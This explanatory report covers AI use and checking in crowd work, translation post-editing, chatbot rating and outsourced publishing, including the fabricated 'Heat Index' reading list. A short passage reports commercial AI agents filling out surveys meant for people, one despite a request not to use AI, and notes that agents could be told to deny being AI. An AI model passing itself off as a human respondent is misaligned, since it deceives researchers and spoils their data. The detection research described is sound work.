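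The researchers also compared the quality of the summaries, but they did not measure whether workers checked them. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the abstract, and the rest kept 31.2%. In earlier research, human judges tended to give higher ratings to summaries that kept more keywords. But a summary can contain every keyword and still report that a drug worked when it didn't. The researchers did not count factual errors, so their results don't show how many AI summaries were wrong or how many mistakes workers had corrected.

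The AI summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. This supports the earlier concern that agreement checks work poorly when workers use the same chatbot.

Directly asking workers not to use AI had a drawback for buyers who only wanted good summaries. The journal version of the study, published in 2025, reports that the request lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. The researchers suspect that it made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. The hurdles did not have this effect. They also didn't reward checking, although workers who have to retype a chatbot's summary do read it, even if they don't read the article.

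### Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy to measure how common AI use was in an ordinary survey. They paid $1.25 for a five-minute version. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as likely AI users. Participants in both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating on Mechanical Turk did not show that a worker avoided AI.

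Each figure comes from about 50 people, and the 8% represents only four. The Mechanical Turk figure may not reflect 41 separate decisions, because about two fifths of participants there had closely related internet addresses. This can be a sign that people are working together or that one person is running several accounts.

Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made AI harder to use but gave workers no reason to write careful answers. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of workers in the no-paste group may still have used AI. They could not apply their usual pasting rule, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 83.7%. In the same group, 29.4% of responses were plainly useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. The keystroke record was missing for 13.7% of responses, and those workers may have switched off the code that blocked pasting.

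On Prolific, Xu and Malkin politely asked people to agree to complete the survey without AI. The number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Only 67.4% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a passage in the survey, compared with 90.9% of the others. Leading chatbots got this question right, so the suspected users who got it wrong had probably answered it themselves without reading the passage carefully. Workers who have not read a passage cannot check an AI's answer about it. But the gap may reflect differences between platforms more than AI use, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all of the comparison group came from Prolific.

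Mechanical Turk's closure on September 30, 2026 means that nobody can repeat the comparison. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers in July. The only reason it gave for the closure was that it had decided "following an assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon did not attribute the closure to workers' use of AI. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organizer, told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years as Amazon put fewer resources into it and rivals arrived. The Next Web article also repeats the 2023 finding as "up to 46%" of the platform's workers, although the study covered 44 people on one task.

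The closure also affected buyers who wanted people to check machine output. Amazon says customers of two of its other services can no longer use Mechanical Turk workers for labeling or "human review workflows".

### Matching chat histories with paid work

The most direct evidence on AI use comes from workers' own chat records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for messages sent while a worker had a study open, and used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

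They found such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%. Even if the AI model missed some cases, the true share could not have been much higher, because workers sent any ChatGPT messages during only 1.8% of submissions. Use did not detectably increase over the three years.

However, about 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, or more than 200 each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven each over about three years. A buyer could therefore avoid most AI use by screening out a few workers. It might help to run a baseline study first and invite back only the people who did well, as *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

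The 1% figure could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. But for the true rate to be 10%, these people would have had to use other chatbots on about nine times as many submissions as ChatGPT. Selection is a bigger worry, because only 767 of the 2,884 eligible people in the original study completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories, and the heaviest users may have been the least willing to donate theirs. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it on studies more than the average Prolific worker does.

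Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. Other workers saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which kept their answers private. Comparing lists with and without a statement about AI use gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, at least 43% of the whole group would have done so. The people who donated their histories were experienced workers with more opportunities to use AI, which may explain part of the gap. Forgetting may explain much of the rest, since the private method raised the estimate so little.

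| Study | Work | Method | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West | Summaries on Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Classifier | 33% to 46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries on Prolific, 2023 | Classifier | 28% to 35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey on Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Pasting and self-report | 84% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Same survey on Prolific, 2025 | Pasting and self-report | 8% of workers |
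| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds of study on Prolific, 2022–2026 | Chat histories | 1% of submissions |

The estimates for Prolific conflict less than they seem to. The researchers chose the summarizing task partly because it was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. If 3% of Prolific submissions involved work of that kind, and workers used AI on a third of them, those submissions alone would produce an overall rate of 1%. The 2023 figures, though old, are probably the better guide for a buyer of summaries or product descriptions, while the 1% figure is a better guide to survey research in general.

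Even the chat histories do not show whether workers checked the answers. Sehgal and colleagues could see what ChatGPT wrote but not what workers submitted. With both texts, a researcher could at least count how often workers changed ChatGPT's answer and, where the correct answer was known, how often the change improved it.

### Pay and the risk of rejection

These studies provide little evidence about low pay. The summarizing studies and Xu and Malkin's surveys all paid between £9 and $15 an hour, and none tested the effect of changing the rate. Xu and Malkin offered a ten-minute version of their survey on Prolific, but they doubled the fee along with the length, so the hourly rate stayed the same. In the longer version, they flagged one person in 50 instead of four.

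In Sehgal and colleagues' data, workers used ChatGPT more often on studies that paid more, even after adjusting for how long the studies took. If low pay drove workers to use AI, one would expect the opposite. But studies that pay more may also ask for more writing, which workers can easily give to a chatbot.

The records give better evidence about the risk of losing pay. Of the submissions they ruled on, researchers approved 99.6% of those with AI help and 99.7% of the rest. They also approved all 60 for which the chat showed that the study had banned AI. In the fifty-cent example, a worker who never checks loses payment on 1% of items. The workers in the records lost it on about 0.4% of assisted submissions, hardly more than the roughly 0.3% for the rest.

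Researchers who buy crowd work often fail to notice AI use or are unsure what to do about it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 believed they had seen AI use. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Only five had used automated detectors.

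Speed is an unreliable sign of AI use. In the larger summarizing study, people who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster than the others. Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than other participants, with a median of ten minutes compared with six, though chance or the difference between platforms could explain this. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI help in longer submissions. A buyer who rejects the fastest workers will probably catch some who pasted an answer unread, but will miss those who took longer because they were switching between the survey and a chatbot.

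### Automated respondents

A worker can also hand over the entire job. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who ask a chatbot for help, people who give an AI agent a link to a survey, and agents that operate on a platform with no human involved. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes full delegation as involving little or no human oversight. A count of AI agents is therefore the closest measure of unchecked work in this research.

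AI agents seem to be rare on most platforms. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk looked more like older scripted bots than chatbots. They gave inconsistent answers and showed little comprehension, whereas real chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

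Prolific, where Gordon works, paid for that study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in pilot testing the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that AI could pass as a survey respondent, objected that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released the tool. The pilot test is good evidence that the detector works on the five agents it covered, but weaker evidence about agents designed to evade it.

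Another study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, is less reassuring. It reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests. Some of the failures may also come from inattentive people who would have taken more care in person, so I would not treat the 41% as the share of participants who were AI agents.

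Xu and Malkin found that some agents follow instructions better than people do. In February 2026 they told three commercial agents to complete their survey. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each completed it in none of 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30. Across all versions of the survey, the agents identified themselves as AI in 61 of the 63 they completed. A simple question about AI use may therefore catch these agents more reliably than it catches people, unless workers tell the agents to deny it.

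### Tasks that a chatbot can do alone

Economists often measure effort by paying people for simple, tedious tasks such as adding numbers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 AI models and submitted the models' answers unchecked. The models were right on all of the additions, 94% of the code-reading items and 90% of the number sequences. They did much worse at counting zeros in a grid (27%) and solving small sudoku puzzles (25%). Newer models generally did better than older ones, so AI probably does badly on fewer of these tasks now.

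At 25 cents per correct answer, every model's answers earned far more than they cost to generate. GPT-5.4, one of the two most accurate models, got 82.5% of answers right, which earned about 20 cents per item after a running cost of roughly one cent. A worker paid this way can profit even from passing on the least accurate model's answers, which were wrong on 43% of items but still made about 13 cents per item.

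Checking would rarely pay on these tasks. To verify a sum or a count of zeros, a worker has to redo it, which takes about as long as doing it without AI. Checking would raise earnings with GPT-5.4 from about 20 cents to at most 24 cents per item, and the worker would usually earn more by spending that time on another item. Workers therefore have an incentive to skip checking, but Belotti and colleagues did not observe whether they do, because the study tested only what AI can do.

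### A correct answer or a human one

Whether AI use harms the buyer depends on what the buyer wanted. A shop that orders product descriptions wants accurate, readable text, so it has no reason to object to a chatbot if the worker catches the mistakes, and it may even get better text. A psychologist who asks people how lonely they feel wants their own answers, so a chatbot's answer is useless however carefully the worker proofreads it.

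The second kind of harm is common in survey research. In 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, workers used AI for a personal or subjective answer, such as an opinion or preference. In 52%, including some of the same submissions, they used it for knowledge or reasoning questions, where even a correct AI answer would spoil a test of what people know.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific users in which about a third admitted using AI on open-ended questions at least sometimes. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. This use is milder than some others, and its output is easy to check because people can quickly tell whether a sentence says what they meant.

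Many buyers want an answer that is both human and correct. Of the 100 experienced researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 58 had hired crowd workers to evaluate the output of AI models, more than for any other purpose. If a worker asks a chatbot for the verdict and passes it on, the buyer has paid for a human check but received one AI model's opinion of another.

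## Surveys and interviews with people paid to check machine output

For some workers, checking machine output is the whole job. Translators correct machine translations, raters grade chatbot answers, and freelancers repair AI drafts that a client could not use. They have no reason to hide the use of AI, because the client supplied the output. The pressure to skip checks comes from a price or time limit that covers only part of the work. Most of the evidence is workers' own reports about their pay and time. A few workers describe cutting checks short, but none of the surveys measured how often that happens.

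### How agencies price post-editing

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation. Agencies usually pay for it by the word, at a lower rate than for translating from scratch, because the machine has already produced a draft.

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) reports a survey of 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland about their rates. The researchers recruited them through the national translators' associations and social media, and about two thirds belonged to an association. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word of the original text for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. In 81% of the post-editing arrangements, the agency applied further discounts through its translation software, typically for passages that resemble earlier translations.

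To turn that rate into hourly pay, we need a speed. One post-editor told Slator, for *Human Translation Speed 2023* (2023), that he did 700 words an hour for full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a human translation. For light post-editing, which only makes the text understandable, he did 1,000. At the Belgian rate, full post-editing would earn him

700 × €0.06 = €42 an hour,

before tax, further discounts and the time he spends finding work.

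At these rates, a translator has to post-edit two thirds faster than they translate to earn the same per hour. In one small test with German texts, machine translation raised output from 585 to 934 words an hour for translators working into French, but only from 453 to 495 for those working into Italian. Expert raters scored the quality about the same with and without it. At the Belgian rates, hourly earnings would fall from about €58 to €56 for the translators working into French and from €45 to €30 for those working into Italian.

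Under a fixed discount, translators aren't paid for the extra time a bad machine draft takes. Of the 81 Belgian respondents who named a preferred way to charge for post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. Many said hourly pay reflects how good the raw translation is. Their agencies paid by the word in 63 of 79 cases.

Payment by the word also rewards haste. Suppose an agency pays €60 for full post-editing of a 1,000-word text. The translator gets the same fee whether they take 86 minutes or rush through in an hour, the time light post-editing takes. If the agency notices one rushed text in 20 and refuses to pay for it, rushing still earns an average of €57 an hour, compared with €42 for careful work. The translator would have to lose another €300 for each rushed text the agency notices before careful work paid as well, by the formula from the fifty-cent example. A translator with a regular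 client may well have that much future work to lose, which gives them a stronger reason to check than most crowd workers have.

Swiss freelancers who worked directly for clients charged for post-editing by the hour in 44 of 62 cases, at an average of about €99. But most Belgian post-editors work through agencies, which may resist hourly pay. Girletti and Lefer cite a focus group with eight British language companies, which considered hourly rates among the least useful ways to price post-editing. The companies also disliked paying by edit distance, a measure of how much the translator changed. Paying this way would encourage unnecessary changes, as would an audit that counts changes.

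### What translators report about pay and quality

Many translators in other surveys are also unhappy with their pay, but the surveys differ on how far rates have fallen. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional body, supported a survey of 381 of its members in August and September 2024. According to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), only a quarter felt that they received fair pay for their experience. The academic summary, *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), adds that people who did more post-editing enjoyed it more, but thought their pay less fair and felt less in control of their work. These are correlations, and translators who struggle to find better-paid work may accept more post-editing.

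The translation company GTS Translation surveyed 3,300 translators, of whom only 212 replied. Of those, 88% did some post-editing and 49% thought AI had significantly influenced what clients expect to pay. Girletti and Lefer also cite two larger European surveys from 2024 with conflicting results. In one, most freelancers reported falling prices, while in the other, about 70% of some 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had risen or held steady.

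None of these surveys measured whether lower rates lead to worse translations. Terribile analyzed 90 million words translated by 879 people for one company, but set out to measure speed. *Source or Target First?*, by Volkart, Girletti and colleagues, compared two reading strategies by recording how long translation students took to post-edit and what share of the machine's errors they corrected. The same measurements would work for comparing two rates of pay.

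### Hourly wages that work like piece rates

AI companies hire people, often through contractors, to label data and grade chatbot answers. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity describe this work in the United States in detail in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a branch of the Communications Workers of America that organizes staff and contractors of Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers, whom they reached through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them.

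Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. But 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and 30% received pay for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests that qualify them for jobs.

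Many of these workers are paid by the hour, but task timers, like quotas, can give them a financial reason to hurry. About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those found it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, one of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would be paid for only five.

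Another Telus rater earned $14 an hour. At that wage, the five-minute review pays $1.17 however long it takes, which is in effect a piece rate. A rater who spends ten minutes on it earns only $7 an hour. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described a harsher rule on some projects, where tasks expired at the time limit and the worker earned nothing for them. Under that rule, a worker with a minute left has a financial reason to submit whatever is ready.

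The timers seem especially wasteful when work is scarce, because raters with empty queues have time to check more carefully but lose pay if they do.

Fear of losing the job should make people careful only if they know that care will protect them. Just 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. The platform or employer had suspended 31% at some point, usually without pay. One contractor at GlobalLogic, which also rates AI output for Google, called the time estimate "the almighty driver" during layoffs. If workers can see their speed but not how anyone judges their accuracy, it is safer for them to protect their speed.

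More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or escalated them because they had too little time. This is often better than submitting unchecked work, because someone with more time or knowledge may then do the task.

### Fifteen minutes to check 500 words

A September 2025 Guardian article on GlobalLogic drew on interviews with ten current and former workers. Casilli (2025), a sociologist quoted in the article, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. General raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge, at $21. About six months after one woman joined, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of roughly 500 words.

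The raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment judged about 14 sentences an hour. A 500-word answer might contain 25 sentences, and researching only a third of them at that pace would take about 36 minutes. Experienced raters may be faster and many sentences are easy, but a thorough check in 15 minutes looks unlikely for any answer with more than a few facts.

Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Her tasks included entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. In late 2024 Google had also told contractors working on Gemini, its chatbot, to stop skipping questions beyond their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The note gives some indication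 of what the rater checked, but contractors could no longer leave the whole task to someone better qualified.

To catch bad ratings, GlobalLogic gave the same AI answers to several raters and had those who disagreed meet to settle on a rating. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their rating. If so, agreement between raters is poor evidence that either checked the answer.

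Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That would limit the damage from a rushed rating, but it does not address the complaint about time. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Contractors who rated answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, were already complaining about pay and workload in 2023. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Some had only three minutes to audit an answer, according to OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*.

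Mindrift, a platform the Pulitzer Center investigated, pays for each accurately completed task instead of by the hour. That gives workers more reason to check, provided the platform can recognize an accurate answer. But many workers reported waiting weeks or months for tasks, and the company acknowledged that the supply of work can fluctuate.

### Told to ask Gemini

Raters may use a chatbot to grade a chatbot because their managers tell them to. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote a video interview with Andrew Lauzon, a union member and GlobalLogic super rater. He said raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on". Managers wanted as many ratings as possible, he said, and did not want anyone to spend an hour on independent research.

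Gemini may then approve its own mistakes. Lauzon's account is unusual because it describes both AI use and a missing check. Estimates of hidden chatbot use on crowd platforms cannot show whether anyone encouraged the workers. But Lauzon is one rater describing one employer, so the account cannot show how common the practice is.

A contractor can also leave workers responsible for a tool's errors. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said that since her team began using AI tools, it seems to spend a quarter of the day answering complaints about quality. The client wants proof that the tool made each error, so the writers search through old versions of the text. She said the proof makes little difference, because the writers are supposed to fix all the tool's errors before the client sees them. This client notices mistakes, which should encourage checking,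 but tracing blame leaves the writers less time to check.

### Fifteen-minute repairs

In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI work grew 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarizes the figures. Upwork had 70% more repair jobs than a year earlier, and searches for "AI cleanup" services on Fiverr grew more than twentyfold from 2023 to 2026. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026) reports that jobs repairing AI-made software and websites have grown 8.3-fold since 2023.

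These numbers measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one growth rate. Freelancer.com counted listings that contained phrases such as "AI hallucination" or "AI error". The count could include jobs that are not repairs, such as building a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, and it will also rise if clients become more open about using AI. Still, the three platforms' own records all point to growing demand.

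The prices clients offer are more informative about checking. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down an offer of about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take about 15 minutes, which would have worked out to at least $133 an hour. At Van Linda's usual rate of $65 an hour, the fee would have covered about half an hour per picture.

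Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours fixing each card in an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. If each picture in the children's book had taken as long, the $500 would have come to between $11 and $19 an hour. The client may not have meant to pay so little. Someone who cannot repair a picture may not know how long the repair takes, particularly after seeing the AI produce the picture in seconds.

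A freelancer who accepts such a fee can work the extra hours at a low wage or stop when the budgeted time runs out. Those with other options can refuse. Van Linda stopped taking repair jobs, and clients disappointed by AI have since come to him for hand-drawn work. Lisa, a graphic designer, lost 60% to 70% of her yearly income as clients asked for repairs instead of new designs, and she has begun to turn repairs down, according to *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d'IA* (Guillaud, 2026). But the average project on Freelancer.com attracts 54 bids, so a client can easily find someone else. The freelancers who take underpriced jobs may be those with the fewest alternatives or those who underestimated the work.

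Futurism describes Richardson, a writer in Georgia who takes jobs rewriting AI text because she needs the money. These jobs make up half of her work. Companies pay less for them than for ordinary writing because they assume that rewriting is easier. She does her own research anyway, because the AI drafts explain too little. Her account shows that low pay does not make everyone skip the check, although the rate clients pay gives her no incentive to keep doing it.

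### Who took part and who asked

| Source | Participants | How they were found | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girletti and Lefer | 370 freelance translators | Translators' associations, social media | University researchers |
| ITI | 381 translators | ITI membership | University researchers with ITI support |
| GTS Translation | 212 translators | Invitations to 3,300 translators | Translation company |
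| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers | Social media, worker networks | Union and advocacy group |
| Guardian, 2025 | 10 GlobalLogic workers | Journalist's interviews | Newspaper |
| Guardian, 2026 | Several freelancers, plus platform data | Journalist's interviews, platforms | Newspaper |

The people in these surveys and interviews were not randomly sampled, and the likely biases run in different directions. Dissatisfied workers are probably more willing to answer a union's survey or talk to a reporter, which would exaggerate how common complaints are. Professional associations, however, may attract more successful translators. Girletti and Lefer note that members tend to charge more or report greater satisfaction than non-members, so averages based on members may overstate what a typical post-editor earns.

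The union and TechEquity also campaign for better pay and conditions for these workers, and their report contains some careless figures. It gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and calls 31% "nearly a quarter". The $15 median wage is easier to trust than the percentages about attitudes, because it is close to the wages workers gave the Guardian. The accounts of tight timers also come from workers at several companies. Workers have a reason to blame time limits for poor ratings, but a contractor could easily disprove a false claim about its limits.

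Evidence from outside rich countries is even thinner. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ on data workers in Asia and Africa, relies on desk research and consultations, so it can describe working conditions but not estimate how many workers face a given time limit or wage.

The largest gap in the survey and interview evidence is how pay affects errors, since raters who feel rushed may still catch most mistakes and raters with plenty of time may miss them. Some contractors already keep records that could help fill it. Telus, for instance, scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks. If a contractor with such scores cut its timer from 30 minutes to 15, it could compare accuracy on similar tasks before and after the change. Suppose raters caught 70% of wrong answers with the longer timer and 55% with the shorter one. Another 15 of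 every 100 wrong answers would get through, and at $16 an hour each rating would cost $4 less. If one answer in ten were wrong, the contractor would save about $267 for each additional error. It would then have to judge whether an error, such as a wrong answer about chemotherapy, does more than $267 of damage.

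## Incident reports from outsourced publishing and consulting

Reporters and officials sometimes work out how unchecked AI text reached newspaper readers or a government client. Their accounts can trace a single piece of work through everyone who might have stopped it, which surveys and experiments rarely do. In the two best-documented cases, a newspaper supplement and a consulting report, the people responsible admitted using AI and missing its errors.

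### How a chain weakens checking

In the fifty-cent example, middlemen reduced the number of complaints that reached the worker. An outsourcing chain also changes what each person in it expects the others to do. In another invented example, a newspaper pays $160 for an article to a syndicator, a company that sells the same material to many newspapers. The syndicator keeps half and pays $80 to an agency, which keeps half and pays $40 to a freelancer, who writes the article with a chatbot. The draft has a 20% chance of containing an embarrassing error. Any of the three sellers could find the error by spending $20 on an hour of checking. If it gets into print, each of them loses $150 in future business.

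A freelancer who thinks nobody else will check has a good reason to check, because spending $20 on it avoids an average loss of 0.20 × $150 = $30. But if the freelancer believes there is an even chance that someone further along will catch the error, the check saves only $15 on average and is no longer worthwhile. The agency and the syndicator can reason the same way. If all three do, together they save $60 of work and lose an average of $90, which a single $20 check would have prevented. Any of them would check if they knew the others were not checking.

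The margins also leave less money for checking. An hour of checking costs an eighth of what the newspaper pays but half of what the freelancer receives.

Blaming only the freelancer makes matters worse. After an error, the syndicator can drop the freelancer and tell the newspaper that it has dealt with the problem. If that cuts the syndicator's own loss from $150 to $50, then even when it knows nobody else has checked, a check saves it only $10 on average, which is less than the check costs. The freelancer now has the most to lose and so, in principle, the best reason to be careful, but losing a client who pays $40 an article may not be much of a threat.

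Relying on someone else's check is often sensible. If a syndicator has checked an article, it would be wasteful for every newspaper that buys it to repeat the check. The arrangement fails when nobody confirms that the syndicator checked the article.

### The "Heat Index" supplement

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published the same summer guide, "Heat Index", with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of the books did not exist, but they were attributed to real authors. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* broke the story, and Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* noted that the first real book was 11th on the list. The newspapers had licensed the guide from King Features, a syndicator owned by the magazine company Hearst. King Features had hired a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, to compile it.

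*At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that Buscaglia asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them. In a Facebook post that PEN America quotes, he wrote that he used AI for background and normally tried to vet it, but had missed this piece entirely.

Buscaglia also made mistakes outside the reading list. An article about hammocks quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. A real Mark Ellison runs a company in the area, but he has never worked for the park service and had never communicated with Buscaglia. Another article quoted a supposed Cornell University food anthropologist who does not work there and may not exist. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he thought he had traced the hammock quotation to a source. He may therefore have believed he had checked it, though he skipped the check on the reading list.

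Neither Buscaglia's fee for "Heat Index" nor the price the newspapers paid appears to be public. He said he had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. If a piece that length takes two hours to research and write, the rate is $7.50 an hour. He freelanced late at night, after a day job that included editing and proofreading for AT&T. He said that people who wanted so much content knew he couldn't write "48 stories or whatever". At two hours each, 48 stories would take two hours every evening for almost seven weeks.

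That workload explains the use of a chatbot better than it explains the missing check. Looking up a book takes about a minute, so checking the whole list would have taken about 15 minutes, worth less than $2 at $7.50 an hour. Looking up three titles at random would have had a 98% chance of exposing at least one fake. Buscaglia did not blame his pay. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he should have taken more time (*A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content*).

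He had some reputation at stake, because his name was on several of the articles. But many items had no byline, and he did not know which newspapers would run his work. "We never get a list of where things ran," he told 404 Media, as quoted in Defector's *Chicago Sun-Times And Philadelphia Inquirer Publish Huge Summer Insert*. A writer who never learns where an article ran is unlikely to hear from readers who find mistakes in it.

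### What King and the newspapers did

King's strict policy against using AI to create content covered freelancers. After the story broke, the company said Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. But a ban on AI does not assign anyone to check facts. Buscaglia said he had submitted his first draft, which King apparently accepted without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King was responsible for editing the draft.

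The ban may even have made checking harder. Writers who break it have a reason to hide their AI use, as some Prolific workers apparently did, so editors can't tell which passages to check most closely.

King had plenty of time to look. Buscaglia assembled the package in February, about three months before it appeared.

At the Sun-Times, the circulation department chose the supplement and nobody read it before publication. A spokesman for Chicago Public Media, the newspaper's owner, said it had never reviewed King's inserts because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have an editorial process (404 Media, *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The circulation staff then put the Sun-Times name on the guide without saying that another company had made it.

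Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, later gave revenue as her reason for quickly approving the continued use of King's supplements: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." Telander, who had recently taken a buyout from the newspaper during cuts in which almost one in five employees left, found that sentence stunning in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Mariotti, another former columnist, asks in *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ* why the editors had not demanded to see the pages. Both men have reasons to be hard on the management, but Bell's own words support their account of how the decision was made.

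This way of buying inserts was normal. Bayne, a former editor of the weekly Chicago Reader, writes in *journalism dreams* that newspapers buy packaged sections because they cost less than work by unionized staff. The packager does any fact-checking at its own expense. Bayne says contracts often require the newspaper to print the section unchanged, although it is not clear whether King's contract did. A newspaper under such a contract could still refuse to run a bad section, but its editors would have less reason to read one closely.

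Defector's *Journalism's Slop Crisis Started Long Before That AI-Generated Summer Insert* describes this material as cheap filler that gives advertisers something wholesome to appear beside. Both newspapers bought the guide as filler but presented it as their own work, with their names on the cover, which made any error far more damaging. Without their names on it, an error might seem to do too little damage to justify the cost of a check, if hardly anyone reads the filler.

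The Inquirer had a policy against AI-generated content too, and its newsroom had no part in the supplement. It had been buying comics, puzzles and other features from King for more than 40 years, but being a reliable supplier of those features did not necessarily make King good at catching invented books.

### How readers found the invented books

The Inquirer printed the guide on Thursday, May 15, and the Sun-Times followed on Sunday, May 18. Someone then sent a photograph of the reading list to a friend who writes about books online, asking whether the titles were real because some sounded exciting. According to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, the friend, who posts as Tina TBR, put the photograph on Instagram on Monday evening, one of her followers posted it on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and 404 Media published its story less than five hours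 later.

The list was unusually easy to catch because it named famous living authors, whose readers know their work. Defector's writer thought weeks or even years might have passed before anyone noticed a list without those names. That is a guess, but it is supported by the fact that the invented experts elsewhere in the guide came to public attention only after the book list had made people suspicious.

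| | Rule about AI | Who checked the text | Known cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Buscaglia | King's ban | Did not check the book list | Lost King as a client |
| King Features | Its own ban | Apparently accepted the first draft | Public criticism |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Policy still in draft | Nobody | Did not charge subscribers for that Sunday's issue |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Its own ban | Nobody in the newsroom | Public criticism, removal of the digital edition |

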